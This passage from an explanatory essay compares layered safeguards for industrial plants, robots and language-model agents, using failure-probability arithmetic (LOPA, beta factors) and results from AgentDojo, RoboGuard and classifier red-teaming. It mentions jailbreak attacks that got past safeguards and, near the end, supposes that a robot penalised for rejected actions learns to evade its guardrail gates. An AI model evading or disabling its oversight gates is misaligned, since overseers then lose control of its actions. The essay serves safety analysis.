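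Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, describe three targets for an intruder in an automated process: the controller's inputs, its program and the commands it sends out. These correspond to the perception, decision and actuation layers. A relief valve limits the damage in all three cases, because it responds to the pressure itself and not to a message about the pressure. Engineers can use such devices in three ways:

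- A physical mechanism can replace a digital one. For example, a plant could use a simple motor starter instead of a drive that technicians configure through software.
- It can work alongside a digital one, so that a pump runs only if the controller and a mechanical pressure switch both allow it.
- It can set an outer boundary, like a steel block just beyond the joint limit in a robot's software.

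Lampe and Gold acknowledge that these controls are hard to scale, because engineers often design each one for a specific situation. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)* also defines engineered controls more broadly than the relief valve suggests, including controls that act at the algorithmic level. Protective logic inside a controller can withstand false inputs, but Lampe and Gold note that it remains vulnerable to an attack on the program itself, for example through a supplier.

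A device that nobody can hack may still be worse at coping with ordinary faults. A turbine that spins too fast can break apart, so many power plants have used a mechanism of weights and springs to shut off the steam when that happens. Kenexis lists this overspeed trip as another mechanical safeguard. But EPRI, a research organization for the electricity industry, calls the mechanical version obsolete and argues that a digital one can eliminate many operating and maintenance problems. A plant that switches may have fewer faults, but it also gives intruders a new target. Keeping both versions would protect against more kinds of failure but require more maintenance.

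Like any fixed limit, a spring also can't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. Physical controls are even cruder for software agents. An operator can leave a network cable unplugged, or require a person to touch a hardware key before each payment. The key stops a remote intruder from paying without help, but it doesn't stop an employee from approving a payment without reading the request.

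### Different safeguards on the same agent

The fairest way to compare layers is to put different safeguards on the same agent and run the same tests. AgentDojo, released in 2024, makes this possible for language-model agents because it measures both successful attacks and completed tasks. The table gives results for several agents, but only the first two rows compare safeguards at different layers under the same conditions.

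| Agent and test | Safeguard | Layer | Remaining harm | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 on ten robot tasks | FailBank training | Decision | Contact cost of 30.8, down from 47.8 | 74.5% of tasks completed, up from 66.0% |
| π0.5 on the same tasks | AEGIS filter | Actuation | Contact cost of 29.0, down from 47.8 | 49.1% of tasks completed, down from 66.0% |
| Robot planner under RoboPAIR attacks | RoboGuard | Decision | 2.3% of unsafe plans executed, down from 92.3% | No safe tasks blocked |
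| Language-model agent on AgentDojo | CaMeL | Actuation | Anything its security policies do not cover | 77% of tasks completed, compared with 84% for an undefended agent |
| Claude models under attack by people | Anthropic's newer classifiers | Perception and decision | One attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions | 0.05% of real-world queries refused |

The first comparison favors training over the filter, but these tests had static obstacles and no attacker. Those conditions suit training, which has nothing to stop a bad decision from reaching the motors.

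The RoboGuard experiments also allow a rough check on whether two safeguards, the planner's own training and RoboGuard, fail together. With plain harmful requests, the robot executed 1.3% of unsafe plans without RoboGuard and 0.2% with it, so RoboGuard missed about 15% of the unsafe plans that got past the planner's training. Under RoboPAIR attacks, the rate fell from 92.3% to 2.3%, so RoboGuard missed only about 2.5%.

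If RoboGuard's mistakes were independent of the planner's, these shares should be similar. One explanation for the difference is that the planner and the checker use the same language model, so they tend to misclassify the same dangerous plans as harmless. So few plain requests got through that the difference could be due to chance. But the calculation is still the right one for any pair of safeguards, because their combined protection depends on how often one fails when the other has already failed.

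### When failures multiply

Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or once in a thousand times, if their failures are independent. Chemical engineers use this kind of multiplication in layers of protection analysis (LOPA), one of six methods that Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, review. It estimates how often an accident will happen as

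accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ,

where each PFD is the probability that one layer of protection fails when the plant needs it.

Suppose a fault that could overfill a chemical tank happens once every ten years. An alarm that calls a worker fails one time in ten, and an automatic shutoff valve fails one time in a hundred. The tank should then overflow about once in 10,000 years. If the company accepts only one overflow in 100,000 years, it needs another layer that fails no more than one time in ten.

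LOPA requires each layer to be independent of the others. If the alarm and the valve use the same level sensor, a stuck sensor disables both, and the engineer can't multiply their failure rates. Reliability engineers describe partial dependence with the beta factor, β, the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the others. If each of n safeguards fails with probability p, and a shared cause disables all of them, the probability that they all fail is about

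βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

For three safeguards that each fail one time in ten and share a tenth of their failures, this gives

0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107,

or about one in a hundred. The combination is more than ten times as likely to fail as it would be with independent safeguards.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if they share a tenth of their failures | All fail, if they share every failure |
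|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 10% |

A fourth safeguard barely helps here, because the shared failures keep the total at 1% or more. Reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would help much more, lowering the total for three safeguards to about 0.2%. The formula is a simplification, since a real shared cause may disable two safeguards and leave the third working.

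Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. They compare one technique that fails one time in a hundred with ten that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but they are no better than one alone if their failures always coincide. The table includes an intermediate case, in which a tenth of their failures are shared and the ten together are about as good as the single better technique.

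Dung and Mai examined seven techniques, including learning from human feedback, debates between AI systems and direct changes to a model's internal representations. They considered seven general conditions under which such techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them, with notable variation. One condition is that developers may be unwilling to make sacrifices for safety, such as accepting a less capable system. The factory surveys suggest that physical guards can also share a reason for failing. A manager who lets workers defeat one guard to save time will probably let them defeat the next, so even guards whose mechanical failures are independent can all be defeated together.

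The analysis is theoretical and includes no measured beta factor for any pair of techniques. Dung and Mai do argue that a less reliable technique is often a better addition to existing safeguards if it has different weaknesses. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. If a second safeguard fails 5% of the time, and only when the first also fails, there is a 5% chance that both fail. If the second instead fails 20% of the time, but independently of the first, that chance is 2%.

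All seven techniques that Dung and Mai examine work through the model's training or design. They left out monitoring and other controls on imperfect systems, but consider these promising additions because they work so differently. This supports spreading safeguards across layers, but safeguards in different layers are not necessarily independent. Feng and colleagues observe that failures in robots rarely stay in the layer where they begin, so one wrong map can defeat both a plan check and a motor filter.

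This arithmetic doesn't work against an attacker who can disable safeguards. Wright and colleagues recommend giving "no or low credit" to any safeguard that an attacker could reach through a digital connection. In the tank example, an intruder who controls the alarm and the valve can overfill the tank, even if the two rarely fail by accident. An overflow pipe that leads to a second tank keeps its credit because it can't be closed through a digital connection. The same rule makes sense for any safeguard that a learning agent can edit or has learned to get around.

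Each added layer also brings its own false alarms. If three safeguards each block 5% of harmless actions, independently of each other, then

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

of harmless actions run into at least one of them. With ten safeguards, the figure is 40%. Workers defeat guards that slow them down, so a robot with ten safeguards could end up with fewer working ones than a robot that started with three.

### Inside the model, outside it, or both

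Kim and colleagues, who described the hot pan, argue that a robot built on a large pretrained model needs several kinds of protection. They distinguish action safety (staying within physical limits), decision safety (doing what makes sense in the situation) and human-centered safety (behaving in ways people expect and can trust). They also consider two alternatives to their design.

One approach is to put safety inside the model, through training or written principles. Its main advantage is that a trained habit can carry over to situations nobody wrote a rule for. But the approach provides no outside barrier, and Kim and colleagues also object that real-world data contain few catastrophic failures for a model to learn from. Developers can stage rare hazards in a simulator, as Zhang and colleagues did for SafeVLA, but only the hazards they think of.

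The other alternative is to add a single external module. In the hot-pan example, neither a motor limit nor a plan checker was enough alone. A module that learns people's preferences and expectations can't stop the robot if it has learned them incorrectly.

This argument against relying on one module is convincing for a home, but less so for a fenced factory cell. If the robot repeats one movement and nobody can enter while it runs, a check on its plans would add false alarms and maintenance for little benefit. A single small module also makes it easier to do the verification Anderson demanded. Kim and colleagues limit their claim to open-ended settings, where tasks and hazards keep changing.

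Kim and colleagues' own design has two gates. The decision gate screens each plan and, if the risk is too high, blocks it and makes the robot plan again or ask the user. The action gate checks the motor commands and corrects them if necessary, even when the decision gate has approved the plan. Separate monitoring software gives both gates estimates of risk. To reduce failures shared with the model, the software uses explicit outputs such as plans and commands, and does not rely on the model's internal activations unless designers have deliberately exposed them. Kim and colleagues also want the guards to share no parameters or training objectives with the model, and as little training data as possible.

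Kim and colleagues raise the most serious objection themselves. A guard that can judge whether a plan makes sense will often be a large pretrained model too. Buying the guard from another company doesn't guarantee independence, because the two models may still share training data, design choices or evaluation methods, and so can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues call for ways to measure this dependence, which would give designers something like a beta factor for a pair of models.

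This objection applies mainly to the decision gate. An action gate that uses equations of motion and its own distance sensor has much less in common with the model.

Kim and colleagues define their guardrail as "non-bypassable", but an operator could still switch it off after too many false alarms. They offer worked scenarios but no experiment, so nobody has yet shown how much protection the two gates add. They also hope the parts of the robot that propose actions will learn to avoid those the gates reject. That would reduce needless stops, but a robot that loses reward for each rejection may learn to evade the gates instead.
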